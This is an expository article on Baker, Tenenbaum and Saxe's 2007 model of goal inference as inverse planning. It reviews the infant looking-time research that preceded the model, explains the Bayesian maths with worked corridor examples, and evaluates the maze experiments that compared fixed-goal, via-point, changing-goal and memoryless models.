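# Chris L. Baker's "Goal inference as inverse planning" (2007) and its origins

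## What infant research had shown about reading goals from movement

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, a six-page paper for the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) argued that people start with a rough model of how someone with a given goal would act, then reason backwards from the actions to the goal using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Their opening example is a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and starts running the other way. She may be crazy. She may have finished an errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next one. Or she may have changed her mind about where she was going.

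All three explanations fit what the woman did, and so would many others, because the same movement could lead to many destinations, and to even more if the walker can make mistakes or change plans. Yet observers easily settle on a likely goal and are usually right, so they must be adding some assumption to what they see. Baker and his colleagues proposed that they assume agents pursue their goals about as efficiently as their situation allows. This idea, called the principle of rationality, came from philosophy and developmental psychology. Much of the evidence that infants already rely on it came from experiments by the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra.

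### Two stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put the principle at the centre of what he called the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. They would predict, for example, that a man who wants wine and believes the bottle on the table holds some will look for a corkscrew. People also take this stance towards animals and machines.

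In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), Csibra and Gergely describe the teleological stance, which explains an action by its end state and the physical surroundings that limit what the agent can do, without referring to mental states. This explanation is acceptable only if the action is an efficient way to reach that end state in those surroundings. If it is, the observer treats the end state as the agent's goal; otherwise the observer has no grounds for attributing that goal. An intuitive version of the test, which Csibra offers in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003), is to ask whether anyone would expect the action if the goal did not require it, as no one would expect a person to uncork an empty bottle.

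Because efficiency links the goal, the action and the constraints, an observer who knows two of them can infer the third. The observer can predict the action from the goal and the constraints, or infer the goal from the action and the constraints, even before the agent reaches it. The observer can also infer a hidden constraint from the action and the goal. For example, if someone who wants wine drills a corkscrew into a bottle, there is presumably a cork in it.

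### The jumping circle

Infants cannot say what they expect, so researchers measure their looking time. An experimenter repeats one event until the infant's interest declines, which psychologists call habituation, and then shows altered versions. Each trial typically ends when the infant has looked away for about two seconds. If infants look longer at one version than another, researchers take it as a sign that that version went against what the infants expected.

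Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this method with an animation of two circles. The small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle between them to reach and touch the large one. After habituation, the experimenters removed the rectangle and showed two test events. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight across, which the infants had never seen it do. The 12-month-olds looked significantly longer at the jump, and their interest did not recover when they saw the straight path. If only visual novelty mattered, they should have looked longer at the straight path.

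A control condition ruled out the possibility that jumps over nothing are simply more fun to watch. The rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so it never blocked the path, but the circle jumped anyway. The infants then saw the same two test events and looked equally long at both. They had seen as many jumps as the first group, but none that was needed to clear an obstacle, so they had no basis for an expectation.

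Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, found the effect at 9 months but not at 6. The effect remained when they removed the signs that the circle was moving under its own power. This was evidence against the psychologist David Premack's popular proposal that infants attribute goals to anything that appears to propel itself. Csibra later reported that self-propulsion makes 12-month-olds more likely to see a goal but is not necessary.

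Later studies using other materials found signs of the ability in younger infants. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (2016), a review, describes an experiment in which infants aged 6 to 8 months looked longer at an agent that needlessly moved objects aside before reaching than at one that snaked around an obstacle in a way no real body could. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* (2011) reports, based on changes in pupil size, that 4-month-olds react to irrational actions, but only when the scene includes a barrier. It is still unclear whether infants are born with this sensitivity or learn it from watching a lot of efficient behaviour.

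The basic result at 12 months has held up well. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) includes a test of 24 infants of that age, who looked longer when an agent took an unnecessary detour to its object than when it went directly. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning that the data were about 324 times more likely if infants expect efficiency than if they do not. The result is more persuasive because the test was only a check on the stimuli. The researchers had hoped to show that infants understand helping, but a preceding experiment with the same age group had not supported that.

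A simpler explanation of the circle experiments is that infants expect things to take the shortest path and have no general idea of efficiency. Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, credits this objection to the psychologist Paul Harris and answers it with a study in which the shortest route was not always the easiest. Twelve-month-olds watched a rectangle crawl like a worm through a gap in a wall to reach a circle. Sometimes the gap was wide, and sometimes it was so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze. For the first group, this gap was the only way through. For the second, the upper part of the wall was missing, so the rectangle could have taken a longer, easier route but never did. Both groups then saw a wall with two gaps, a narrow one on the direct line and a wide one further off. Infants in the first group looked longer when the rectangle chose the narrow gap.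 They seem to have expected it to take the easier detour, which a preference for the shortest path cannot explain.

The second group's results are harder for the theory to explain. Their looking times showed the opposite pattern, as if they expected more squeezing, whereas infants who had watched the circle's needless jumps formed no expectation. Gergely suggests that the second group either attributed a fixed habit to the rectangle or assumed it had a good reason they could not see. Both explanations are possible, but he offers them after the fact, and if an observer can always assume an unseen good reason, the principle can be reconciled with almost any behaviour.

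### Goals and obstacles out of sight

The circle experiments tested only whether infants could predict an action from a known goal. In *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003), Csibra, Bíró, Koós and Gergely tested whether infants could also infer a hidden goal or a hidden obstacle, which is harder. For the obstacle, they showed a ball jumping towards another ball while a screen covered the ground beneath the jump. When they removed the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it. An empty floor is physically possible, so it would surprise only infants who had assumed that the ball jumped for a reason.

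To test whether infants could infer a hidden goal, the experimenters showed them a chase. A small ball went through a gap between two barriers and left the scene, and a bigger ball, too large for the gap, went round and continued after it. The infants never saw how the chase ended. In one test the experimenters widened the gap, and 12-month-olds looked longer when the big ball still took the detour than when it followed the small ball through. In another they revealed the part of the scene where the balls had gone. The small ball stopped there, and the infants looked longer when the big ball went past it than when it stopped beside it. Nine-month-olds failed to infer either the goal or the obstacle.

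Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, saw two weaknesses in the test with the revealed ending. The passing ending contained more motion, which might have held infants' attention, and every infant had seen the same beginning, so the test could not show that the preference depended on the chase. They equalised the motion and added a group who saw the larger ball drop in from above and bounce away instead of pursuing. After the chase, 20 infants looked at the passing ending for an average of 14.59 seconds and at the catching ending for 11.03. The 23 infants in the other group showed no preference. This is a weak replication, because the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .035) and the two groups did not differ reliably from each other, which is the most important comparison for the argument. Wagner and Carey called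 the ability fragile.

Both studies also played each ending repeatedly within a trial, so the infants could have learned the outcome from the first showing and judged it afterwards. In 2009 Southgate and Csibra, in *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, showed 32 infants a single chase with a single ending. Half of them saw barriers that made the pursuer's detours necessary; the rest saw identical movements on open ground. With the barriers, infants looked for 14.9 seconds if the pursuer stopped short of its target and 8.4 seconds if it caught up. Without them, the times were 10.1 and 12.6 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This time the interaction between barriers and ending was significant (p = .03), so the case for inferred goals is firmer than it was in 2005, though each of the four groups had only eight infants. The infants could still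 conceivably have worked out the goal only on seeing the ending. Southgate and Csibra think this unlikely, because the infants would have had to store twenty seconds of unexplained movement in detail and then assess it afterwards.

### The head touch

Infants also act on what they see, but this evidence is much more contested. In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had shown 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by bending forward and touching it with his forehead. A week later two thirds of them did the same, which is odd if infants care about efficiency, since using a hand would have worked. Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király proposed in 2002 that the infants had noticed the adult's free hands and concluded that using the head must have some advantage. They repeated the demonstration with a model who acted cold. In one condition she held a blanket around herself with both hands,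 and in the other she left her hands free on the table. Nine of 13 infants copied the head touch when her hands were free, compared with 3 of 14 when her hands were occupied. By Gergely's account, the infants who saw her hands occupied understood why she had used her head and that the reason did not apply to them.

In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues, now including Bekkering, proposed an explanation based on how infants move their own bodies. An infant who bends down to touch a lamp with its head props itself up with its hands on the table, and only the model with free hands had shown that posture. They found that infants rarely copied a model who held her hands in the air, but often copied one whose hands rested on two balls on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that such results have other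 explanations. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed another. They suspected that infants are so distracted by the sight of a woman wrapped to the neck in a blanket that they miss what she does with her head. They first reproduced the original pattern, with 10 of 14 infants copying the free-handed model and 4 of 14 the wrapped one. Then they let a third group get used to the blanket during five minutes of play before the demonstration. The model's hands were still occupied, but 11 of these 15 infants copied the head touch.

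That is hard to reconcile with the rational account, which predicts little copying whenever the model's hands are busy. The reverse manipulation was less decisive. When the experimenter placed bright smiley faces beside a model whose hands were free, 8 of 15 infants copied her, a rate not reliably different from either original condition. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, then tested 63 children in two studies and found no difference in copying between visible and covered hands in either. Their experimenters did not act cold, so the children may not have seen the reason for the blanket. Still, an effect that depends on such details is poor evidence for a general principle, though the looking-time experiments do not rely on it.

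### Why the chicken crossed the road

Adults who watch the jumping circle say that it wants to reach the other circle and thinks the rectangle is solid. "Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age" (1995) credited infants with a similar interpretation. By 1998, Csibra and Gergely had come to think that infants could produce the same results without attributing desires or beliefs to the circle. They illustrated the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by the chicken's desire.

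The two answers cite different things, though they sound interchangeable. The first cites something that comes after the action, and it satisfies because being on the other side makes crossing sensible. The second cites the chicken's desire, which came before the crossing, as a causal explanation would. Yet nobody who hears it checks whether the desire caused the movement. People accept it for the same reason they accept the first, that crossing is a reasonable way to get what the chicken wants. Csibra and Gergely concluded that explanation by desires has two stages. The observer first works out which end state would justify the action in the circumstances, then attributes to the agent a desire for that end state and beliefs about those circumstances. An infant who stopped after the first stage would still make all the right predictions about the circle, because the circle has no mistaken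 beliefs and its picture of the world matches the world.

Csibra and Gergely considered three other ways in which the two kinds of explanation might be related. They might be unrelated, but then it would be a coincidence that people who accept one of the chicken answers tend to accept the other. Teleology might derive from an earlier grasp of intentions, but no one had shown such a grasp as early as 9 months. Or the infants might be attributing desires all along, with the teleological description merely a shorthand, and Csibra and Gergely admitted that their data could not exclude this. They proposed testing children with autism, who have specific trouble attributing mental states and so should fail tasks like the jumping circle if teleology depends on that ability. Csibra's 2003 review cites two studies in which people with autism attributed goals to animated shapes just as others do. This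 favours an independent teleological system, although success with shapes later in life is indirect evidence about infants.

In their view, children add mental states to the scheme because the actual situation does not always justify an action. Searching an empty cupboard for biscuits is inefficient given the facts, but sensible for someone who believes there are biscuits inside. Later evidence that infants can also follow false beliefs has challenged the 1998 timetable. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* (2021) reports that when animated rabbits knew a toy had moved to a new box, infants preferred to look at a rabbit that opened that box. When the rabbits wrongly thought the toy was still in the old box, infants preferred to look at one that opened the old box. Such results would show that some infants can represent beliefs, but not that infants need to do so to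 make sense of a jumping circle.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had already presented a mathematical model that, by their account, qualitatively reproduced several of these infant inferences. They wanted a way to compare possible goals, which the teleological stance does not provide. Its yes-or-no test of efficiency was enough to judge the small circle's jump, because the circle had only one place to go. But the woman in the street could be going to any of dozens of places, many of which would justify her turning round, and the test cannot rank them.

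## Running a plan backwards: the model and its three kinds of goal

Ranking goals requires degrees of confidence. In 2005, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe objected in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* that the infant researchers' account had none. Gergely and Csibra wrote almost as if infants deduced the goal, whereas people find one goal somewhat more likely than another and become more certain as they watch. The objection is more to the theory's form than to the evidence for it. Looking times from small groups of infants are too coarse to show whether any one infant was 60 or 90 percent sure.

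The alternative came from research on vision, which scientists often describe as "inverse graphics". Graphics turns a scene into an image, and the visual system has to infer the scene from the image, although many scenes could have produced it. Planning likewise turns a goal into a series of actions, so Baker and colleagues proposed that observers infer the goal by running a model of planning in reverse, which they called inverse planning. The theorist specifies how goals lead to actions, a problem economists and computer scientists had studied for decades, and then uses Bayes' rule to work back from actions to goals.

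### Infants and a mouse

Baker and colleagues began with simplified versions of the infant experiments. For the jumping circle, they gave the model curved paths over an obstacle, moved the obstacle out of the way, and calculated how improbable a curved and a straight path would then be. Improbability stood in for the infants' looking time. The curved path was far less probable than the straight one, consistent with the infants' looking times. When the original curved paths had no obstacle to clear, the two were about equally probable, which also matched the infants' results. In that case, with nothing to explain the curve, the model favoured the more complex goal of reaching the end by way of a particular point. The looking times cannot show whether the infants did the same or simply had no expectation.

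They also recast the forehead-and-lamp study as a navigation problem. Given three curved paths around an obstacle, the model predicted a straight path once the way was clear, but it predicted another curve when the same three paths came with no obstacle. The analogy is loose, since a detour stands in for an odd use of the head and nobody imitates anything. The infant finding has since come into doubt, so matching it is weak evidence for the model.

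Their own experiment was a better test, because it measured changes in confidence. Sixteen adults watched animations, seen from above, of a mouse running to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall. They knew that the mouse had learned where the cheese was and would take a more or less direct path from wherever it started. Each person saw two sets of four runs. In one set the mouse took such a path, and in the other it always ran to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box before going to the cheese. The first run was identical in both sets. All eight runs passed through the spot, so "get to the cheese" and "get to the cheese via that spot" were both logically possible goals in either set.

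After each run, the observers saw two possible paths from a new starting place and rated which the mouse would take, from 1 (definitely the direct path) to 7 (definitely the path through the spot). With the direct runs, they leaned towards the direct path throughout. With the indirect runs, they leaned the same way at first but moved towards the indirect path with each run. A Bayesian observer would shift gradually like this, because the simple goal starts out more likely, but each further detour would be another coincidence if that were the mouse's goal. A purely deductive observer would have no reason to shift gradually, since both readings remained possible throughout.

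### Who was first

The model tracked this shift well. In 2007, Baker and colleagues called their new experiments "the first quantitative tests" of inverse planning as an account of human goal inference. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because the abstract of their 2005 paper had already reported a fit to adults' quantitative predictions. But the 2005 test was slight. It compared the model with eight average ratings, after adjusting two parameters of a curve that converted the model's odds to the 1-to-7 scale, and it included no rival model. It also asked people where the mouse would go next and left the goal implicit. The 2007 experiments asked about goals directly, used about a hundred animations and compared several models, so "the first detailed test" would be fair.

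At NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the 2005 paper also appeared, Verma and Rao presented *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*. It describes a program that tracks a teacher's moves through a 7-by-7 maze and updates the probability of three possible goals at each step. In one demonstration, the teacher's recorded path was noisy, included a detour and stopped short of the goal, but the program still identified the most likely goal and went there without the detour. Verma and Rao had already described this demonstration in a technical report, *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments*, dated February 2005, months before the conference. That report extended a Bayesian model of imitation that Rao had published in 2004 with Aaron Shon and Andrew Meltzoff, the psychologist behind the forehead study.

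Verma and Rao's text on Bayesian goal inference in a maze has an earlier date than that of Baker's group. They suggested experiments on human subjects but reported none. Baker's group contributed the name "inverse planning" and the comparison with people.

The two models also base their predictions of behaviour on different information. Verma and Rao's program explores the maze, records which actions worked for each goal, and uses that record in place of the teacher's. Baker and colleagues instead calculated the expected behaviour from the layout and the penalty for moving. If someone removes a wall, their model can predict the new path at once, as the infants watching the circle seemed to. They criticised the 2004 imitation model for lacking this ability. The criticism applies less fully to Verma and Rao, whose program also learns a map it can use to make new plans, but its goal inferences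 still rely on the stored record.

Inverse reinforcement learning is an earlier, related approach. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of inferring an agent's rewards from behaviour assumed to be optimal. They found that a great many reward functions fit any given behaviour. In the extreme case, if nothing earns the agent a reward, anything it does is optimal. They therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Baker and colleagues thought inverse reinforcement learning came closest to how people reason, but that people consider a much narrower range of possibilities, such as reaching an object or a place. They therefore restricted the model to a list of such goals and gave each a prior probability, which is its probability before any evidence.

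### From costs to goals

The calculation starts from a Markov decision problem (MDP), which lists the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each, what those actions lead to and what they cost. In the mazes, the agent's state is its square on a grid. It can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares unless a wall blocks the way, and every move succeeds. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a longer journal paper on the same framework, sets the cost of a move in proportion to its distance, so a step up, down or sideways costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2 (about 1.41). Staying put also costs 1. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path.

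The experimenters told the human observers about the goals and the walls, but did not tell them the penalty for each step or that every move would succeed. Baker and colleagues assumed that people already have such expectations, and acknowledged that future research should test this assumption.

A step can be cheap in itself and still lead the wrong way, so the model scores each action by everything that follows from it. For an agent with a given goal, the value of an action is

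Q = −(cost of this step + expected cost of the rest of the journey)

The minus sign means that cheaper actions score higher. To find the expected costs, a computer starts with a guess for every square, recalculates each figure from those of the neighbouring squares, and repeats until the numbers settle. The agent then chooses according to

P(action) ∝ exp(βQ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's probability is its exp(βQ) divided by the sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions, so the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it moves at random, and at high β it almost always takes the best action. At β = 1, an action whose Q is one unit lower than another's is about 2.7 times less likely. Baker and colleagues call this a "soft" principle of rationality because it makes inefficient actions improbable without ruling them out.

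Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The probability of the path given the goal is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and P(goal) is the prior.

In a small example, an agent stands in a corridor with goal A three squares to its left and goal B three squares to its right. If its first step is to the left, the whole trip takes 3 moves if the goal is A and 5 if the goal is B, because the agent has to come back. For a first step to the right, the totals are reversed. For simplicity, the example uses these shortest-path lengths as costs. The full model uses the higher costs that an agent should expect if it will keep making mistakes. The example also leaves out standing still, which would not affect the comparison between A and B.

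At β = 1, an agent heading for A goes left with probability

exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) = 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.0067) = 0.88

At β = 1, an agent heading for B goes left with probability 0.12. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, one step to the left therefore raises the probability of A to 0.88. The same step raises it only to 0.62 at β = 0.25 and to 0.9997 at β = 4, the lowest and highest values that Baker and colleagues tried in 2007. One step can therefore be weak evidence or nearly conclusive, depending on β. The result also depends on the prior. If B had been four times as likely as A beforehand, the step at β = 1 would raise the probability of A only to 0.65.

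### Three kinds of goal

In the fixed-goal model, described so far, the agent has one goal and keeps it. The model can explain a departure from the shortest path only as a mistake, so under this model, the woman who turns and runs is erratic. It can accommodate a whole path with such a turn only if β is low, and Baker and colleagues note that a low β fits most paths moderately well and none particularly well.

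In the via-point model, the agent may have to pass through an intermediate place on the way to its destination. It has a complex goal of this kind with probability κ (kappa), and a simple goal, as before, with probability 1 − κ. The observer does not know the intermediate place, so the model adds up the probabilities over all the candidates. A suitable via-point can account for many detours, which could make the model too flexible, but the complex goals must share κ among them, and this limits the problem. On the 17-by-9 grid of the 2009 paper, with κ at 0.5 and any square a possible via-point, each complex goal starts out roughly 150 times less likely than the simple goal with the same destination. A small wobble in the path will not overcome that difference, but a long detour can, and so can a habit like the mouse's.

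In the changing-goal model, before each new step, the agent keeps its current goal with probability 1 − γ (gamma) and otherwise switches to one of the other goals, all equally likely. The model includes no reason for the switch, and the agent plans each step as if its current goal were permanent.

The via-point model reduces to the fixed-goal model when κ is zero, and the changing-goal model does the same when γ is zero. When γ is 0.5 with two goals, or 0.67 with three, the agent in effect draws a new goal at random before every step, so only its latest move is evidence of its current goal. Baker and colleagues later treated this memoryless model as a rival in its own right, because it amounts to a simple rule of thumb that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards.

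The 2007 and 2009 papers both call the fixed-goal model M1, but the 2009 paper swaps the other two labels, making M2 the changing-goal model and M3 the via-point model. The 2009 paper also calls the memoryless model H and sets its γ to 1, so values of γ cannot be compared directly between the two papers. In the 2005 paper, γ was the factor by which the prior favoured simple goals.

### Two steps left, one step right

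Suppose the agent in the corridor takes two steps towards A and then one back towards B, with β still at 1. Each step has probability 0.88 if it leads towards the current goal and 0.12 if it leads away.

In the fixed-goal model, the three steps together have probability 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.093 if the goal is A, and 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.013 if it is B. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 0.093 / (0.093 + 0.013) = 0.88. The step back cancels one of the steps forward, and the order of the steps makes no difference.

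The changing-goal model, with γ = 0.25, takes the steps in turn:

- After the step towards A, the probability of A is 0.88, as before.
- The agent may now switch, which lowers A to 0.88 × 0.75 + 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.69. Another step towards A multiplies this by 0.88, and the 0.31 for B by 0.12. Rescaled to add up to 1, the results give A 0.94.
- Another possible switch lowers A to 0.72. The step towards B then leaves 0.72 × 0.12 = 0.086 for A against 0.28 × 0.88 = 0.246 for B, so B gets 0.246 / (0.086 + 0.246) = 0.74.

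The third step reverses the inference from the first two. The via-point model could also favour B here, if the agent had to pass through a square two to the left before going to B. All three steps would then be efficient, with a joint probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.68, against 0.093 for an agent heading for A with no via-point. But seven squares in the corridor could be the via-point. At κ = 0.5, this particular one is therefore seven times less likely in advance than no via-point at all, and the two explanations end up almost equally probable.

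An observer who has seen all three steps can also ask what the agent wanted at the start. For this the changing-goal model needs to know how well each possible initial goal predicts the later steps. If the goal at step two was A, the move towards B at step three had probability 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.31. If it was B, the figure is 0.69. Working back one more step, the last two moves together had probability

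0.75 × 0.88 × 0.31 + 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.69 = 0.225

if the agent began with A, and

0.25 × 0.88 × 0.31 + 0.75 × 0.12 × 0.69 = 0.130

if it began with B. Multiplying these by the 0.88 and 0.12 from the opening step gives 0.198 and 0.016, so A gets 0.93. That is higher than the 0.88 it had at the time, because the next move also went towards A.

| Probability that the goal is A | Fixed-goal, at the time | Fixed-goal, in hindsight | Changing-goal, at the time | Changing-goal, in hindsight |
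|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, towards A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Step 2, towards A | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Step 3, towards B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

When applied to a completed path, the fixed-goal model has to give the same answer for every step, since it allows the agent only one goal. The via-point model also has to give the same final destination for every step. Only the changing-goal model can infer that the agent was probably heading for A at the start and for B at the end, so showing people the whole path and asking about an earlier moment can distinguish the models.

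## The maze experiments and what separates the models

Baker and colleagues needed displays for which the models made different predictions, to see which model came closest to human judgment. In 2007 they used short animations of an "alien" moving around a room seen from above, much like the displays in the infant experiments. The letters A, B and C marked its three possible goals. A was always in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, while C had four possible positions. A wall extended up from the bottom edge of the room. It was either solid, so that the alien had to go around the top, or had a gap in the middle.

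In their 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues called these scenes "maze-world" and described them in more detail. The room was a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The alien was a small circle that left a trail, so viewers did not have to remember its route. According to the instructions, aliens could pass through gaps but not walls, and each video showed a different alien.

In one path, the alien goes over the top of the wall and then turns down towards B. If the wall is solid, going over the top is the only way to reach either A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely until the alien had passed the wall. If the wall has a gap, an alien heading for B could have taken a shortcut through it. Going round therefore counts against B, and people rated B significantly lower while the alien was doing so. When the alien turned towards B, they quickly switched to B.

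The model produces the same drop. At β = 2, the value that later fitted these judgments best, an alien heading for B is about 7.4 times less likely to take a step that adds one unit to its expected cost than the best step. A few such steps therefore make B improbable.

This comparison is the clearest evidence in the experiments that people think about possible routes. The alien's movements were identical with and without the gap, so a rule based only on movement would have given the same answer both times.

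### Judging the goal along the way

In the first experiment, 16 members of the MIT community watched 100 animations, each of which stopped before the alien reached a goal. The shortest came first, so that nobody would know how a path ended when judging its beginning. After each animation, participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale, from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The researchers converted each person's ratings into shares adding up to 1, then averaged them across participants.

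They then correlated each model's probabilities with these averages. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. With each model at its best settings, the correlation was 0.83 for the fixed-goal model, 0.94 for the via-point model and 0.98 for the changing-goal model.

The fixed-goal model did worst because it gives early and late moves equal weight. After the alien has taken many steps toward one goal, the model needs a lot of evidence before it favours another, whereas people changed their minds within a step or two. The model's best results came with β set to 0.5, where it treats much of the alien's route as noise.

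The other two models both respond quickly to a late turn. If the alien goes around a wall instead of through its gap and then heads for B, one model can infer a via-point above the wall and the other a change of goal. Both infer that the alien's current goal is B, and participants had to judge only the current goal, so Baker and colleagues said that this experiment ruled out only the fixed-goal model.

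### Judging in hindsight

The second experiment tested the part of the path where the two explanations differ. Sixteen new participants saw 95 displays, each with a long path and a mark at some earlier point. They rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at the mark, taking into account everything it did afterwards. If the alien ended up heading for B, then B must be the more likely goal at every mark under the via-point model, while A can be more likely at the early marks under the changing-goal model.

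People's answers varied along the path. The best correlations with these answers were 0.60 for the fixed-goal model, 0.78 for the via-point model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model.

The model that allows goals to change clearly performed best, but the task favoured it. Asking what an alien had in mind at a particular moment suggests that it may have had something else in mind at another. Baker and colleagues later acknowledged that this may have biased people towards seeing changes of goal. The experiment shows that people do not always assume one destination throughout, but it does not show that they never think of via-points. The researchers had already noted in 2007 that these paths gave less evidence of via-points than the mouse's repeated detours in their 2005 experiment.

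### A rival without memory

The memoryless model, which uses only the latest move, was a closer competitor to the changing-goal model, which combines evidence from the whole path. The memoryless model reached 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.92 in the second, compared with 0.98 and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. The 2007 paper included it as a column in its tables but did not discuss it as a rival.

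Another 2007 result fits the memoryless model fairly well. The hindsight ratings correlated at 0.89 with the ratings the first group gave for the same points without knowing what came next. A memoryless observer would give identical answers in both tasks, because it would consider only the move at the marked point.

The method of fitting makes such small differences hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues tried six values of β for each model, combined them with several values of κ or γ where the model had one, and compared the highest correlations. They did not test the chosen settings on separate data, and a model with more settings has more chances to fit noise. This could account for a lead of 0.02, but it cannot explain the fixed-goal model's poor result in the first experiment, where even the worst setting of the changing-goal model reached a correlation of 0.91.

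Averaging the ratings also hides how individuals reasoned. If the average rating for A is 0.6, everyone may have been 60 percent sure, or some people may have been almost certain of A and others of B. Only the first case would show that people hold the graded beliefs the theory describes. A high correlation also does not require the model's probabilities to be right, because they could rise and fall with people's ratings even if the model were consistently too cautious.

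### The 2009 retest

The 2009 paper addressed the problem of fitting. Its first two experiments had nearly the same design as those of 2007. Each had 16 participants, and the first used 99 displays and the second 95. The paper does not state whether the ratings were new, so its agreement with the earlier results may not be an independent replication.

Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), explains the method, bootstrap cross-validation. A computer drew 50 data points at random, allowing repeats, and found the model settings that fitted them best. It then tested the model on the points it had not drawn, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. A model that had fitted random noise in the drawn points would do worse on the rest.

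| Model | Experiment 1, best fit in 2007 | Experiment 1, cross-validated in 2009 | Experiment 2, best fit in 2007 | Experiment 2, cross-validated in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Via-point | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Changing-goal | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Memoryless | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal model still outperformed the memoryless one, with p = 0.032 in the first experiment and p = 0.0168 in the second. Each p-value is the fraction of the 10,000 runs in which the order of the two models was reversed. The procedure resampled data points, not people, so it cannot show how the models would compare if 16 other people had taken part. The data points also overlap, because many displays show shorter and longer stretches of the same path.

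Particular displays are better evidence of the difference between the models than the p-values are. Baker and colleagues examined the tenth and eleventh steps of the paths in displays where the wall had a gap. At the tenth, the alien's latest moves were equally consistent with A and B, but its earlier route was informative. When it had gone round the wall, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The memoryless model gave the two nearly equal ratings, because it could not use the earlier route at any value of β.

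At the eleventh step, some aliens made another ambiguous move, and people continued to favour A. Others turned clearly towards B, and people switched to B. The fixed-goal model still favoured A after this turn, and the via-point model moved only weakly towards B. The changing-goal model matched people's judgments in both cases. These two steps produced all of the memoryless model's largest errors and most of the largest errors of the fixed-goal and via-point models. All four models made similar predictions on most displays, so a model could fail to capture something important about human judgment and still reach 0.96.

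### Planning or only memory

Baker and colleagues based the memoryless model on simple rules that other researchers had proposed for recognising intentional movement. These rules use cues such as how quickly two objects approach each other. If people relied on such cues, they would not need to think about plans.

But the memoryless model uses much more information than a cruder rule that compares the alien's direction with a straight line to each goal. As Baker sets out, the model gets the probability of the latest step from the same planning calculation as the other models, and that calculation includes the walls and the best routes around them. The cruder rule would favor A, in the upper corner, when the alien climbed over a solid wall, although people rated A and B about equally likely at that stage.

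Comparing the changing-goal and memoryless models therefore tests whether people use the earlier path, but not whether they reason about plans, because both models assume that they do. The evidence for planning comes from comparing solid walls with walls that have a gap. That evidence is convincing, but Baker and colleagues did not fit a rule based on movement alone to these ratings, so the experiments do not show how much better a planning model would fit than such a rule.

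Later work did compare planning models with models based on simple motion cues. In Baker's thesis, the planning model better predicted how people judged chasing and fleeing. *Help or Hinder*, by Ullman, Baker and colleagues, made a similar comparison for judgments about whether one agent was helping or hindering another. Those tasks involve interacting agents, however, and cues that fail there might still predict judgments about a single alien in a room.

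### Two loose ends

The via-point model's result in the hindsight task fell from 0.78 in 2007 to 0.58 in 2009. The 2009 paper does not explain the drop, and cross-validation does not account for it, since the best fit to all the 2009 data was only 0.59. The drop does not change which model performed best, but the via-point model's advantage over the fixed-goal model was no longer significant (p = 0.44).

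The best-fitting settings also differed between tasks. In 2009 the best γ for the changing-goal model was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Under the 2009 definition, an alien that draws a new goal may draw the one it already has, so with three goals the chance of a real change before each step is two thirds of γ, or about 0.17 and 0.43. These figures are in line with the best values from 2007, which were 0.10 to 0.25 and 0.50.

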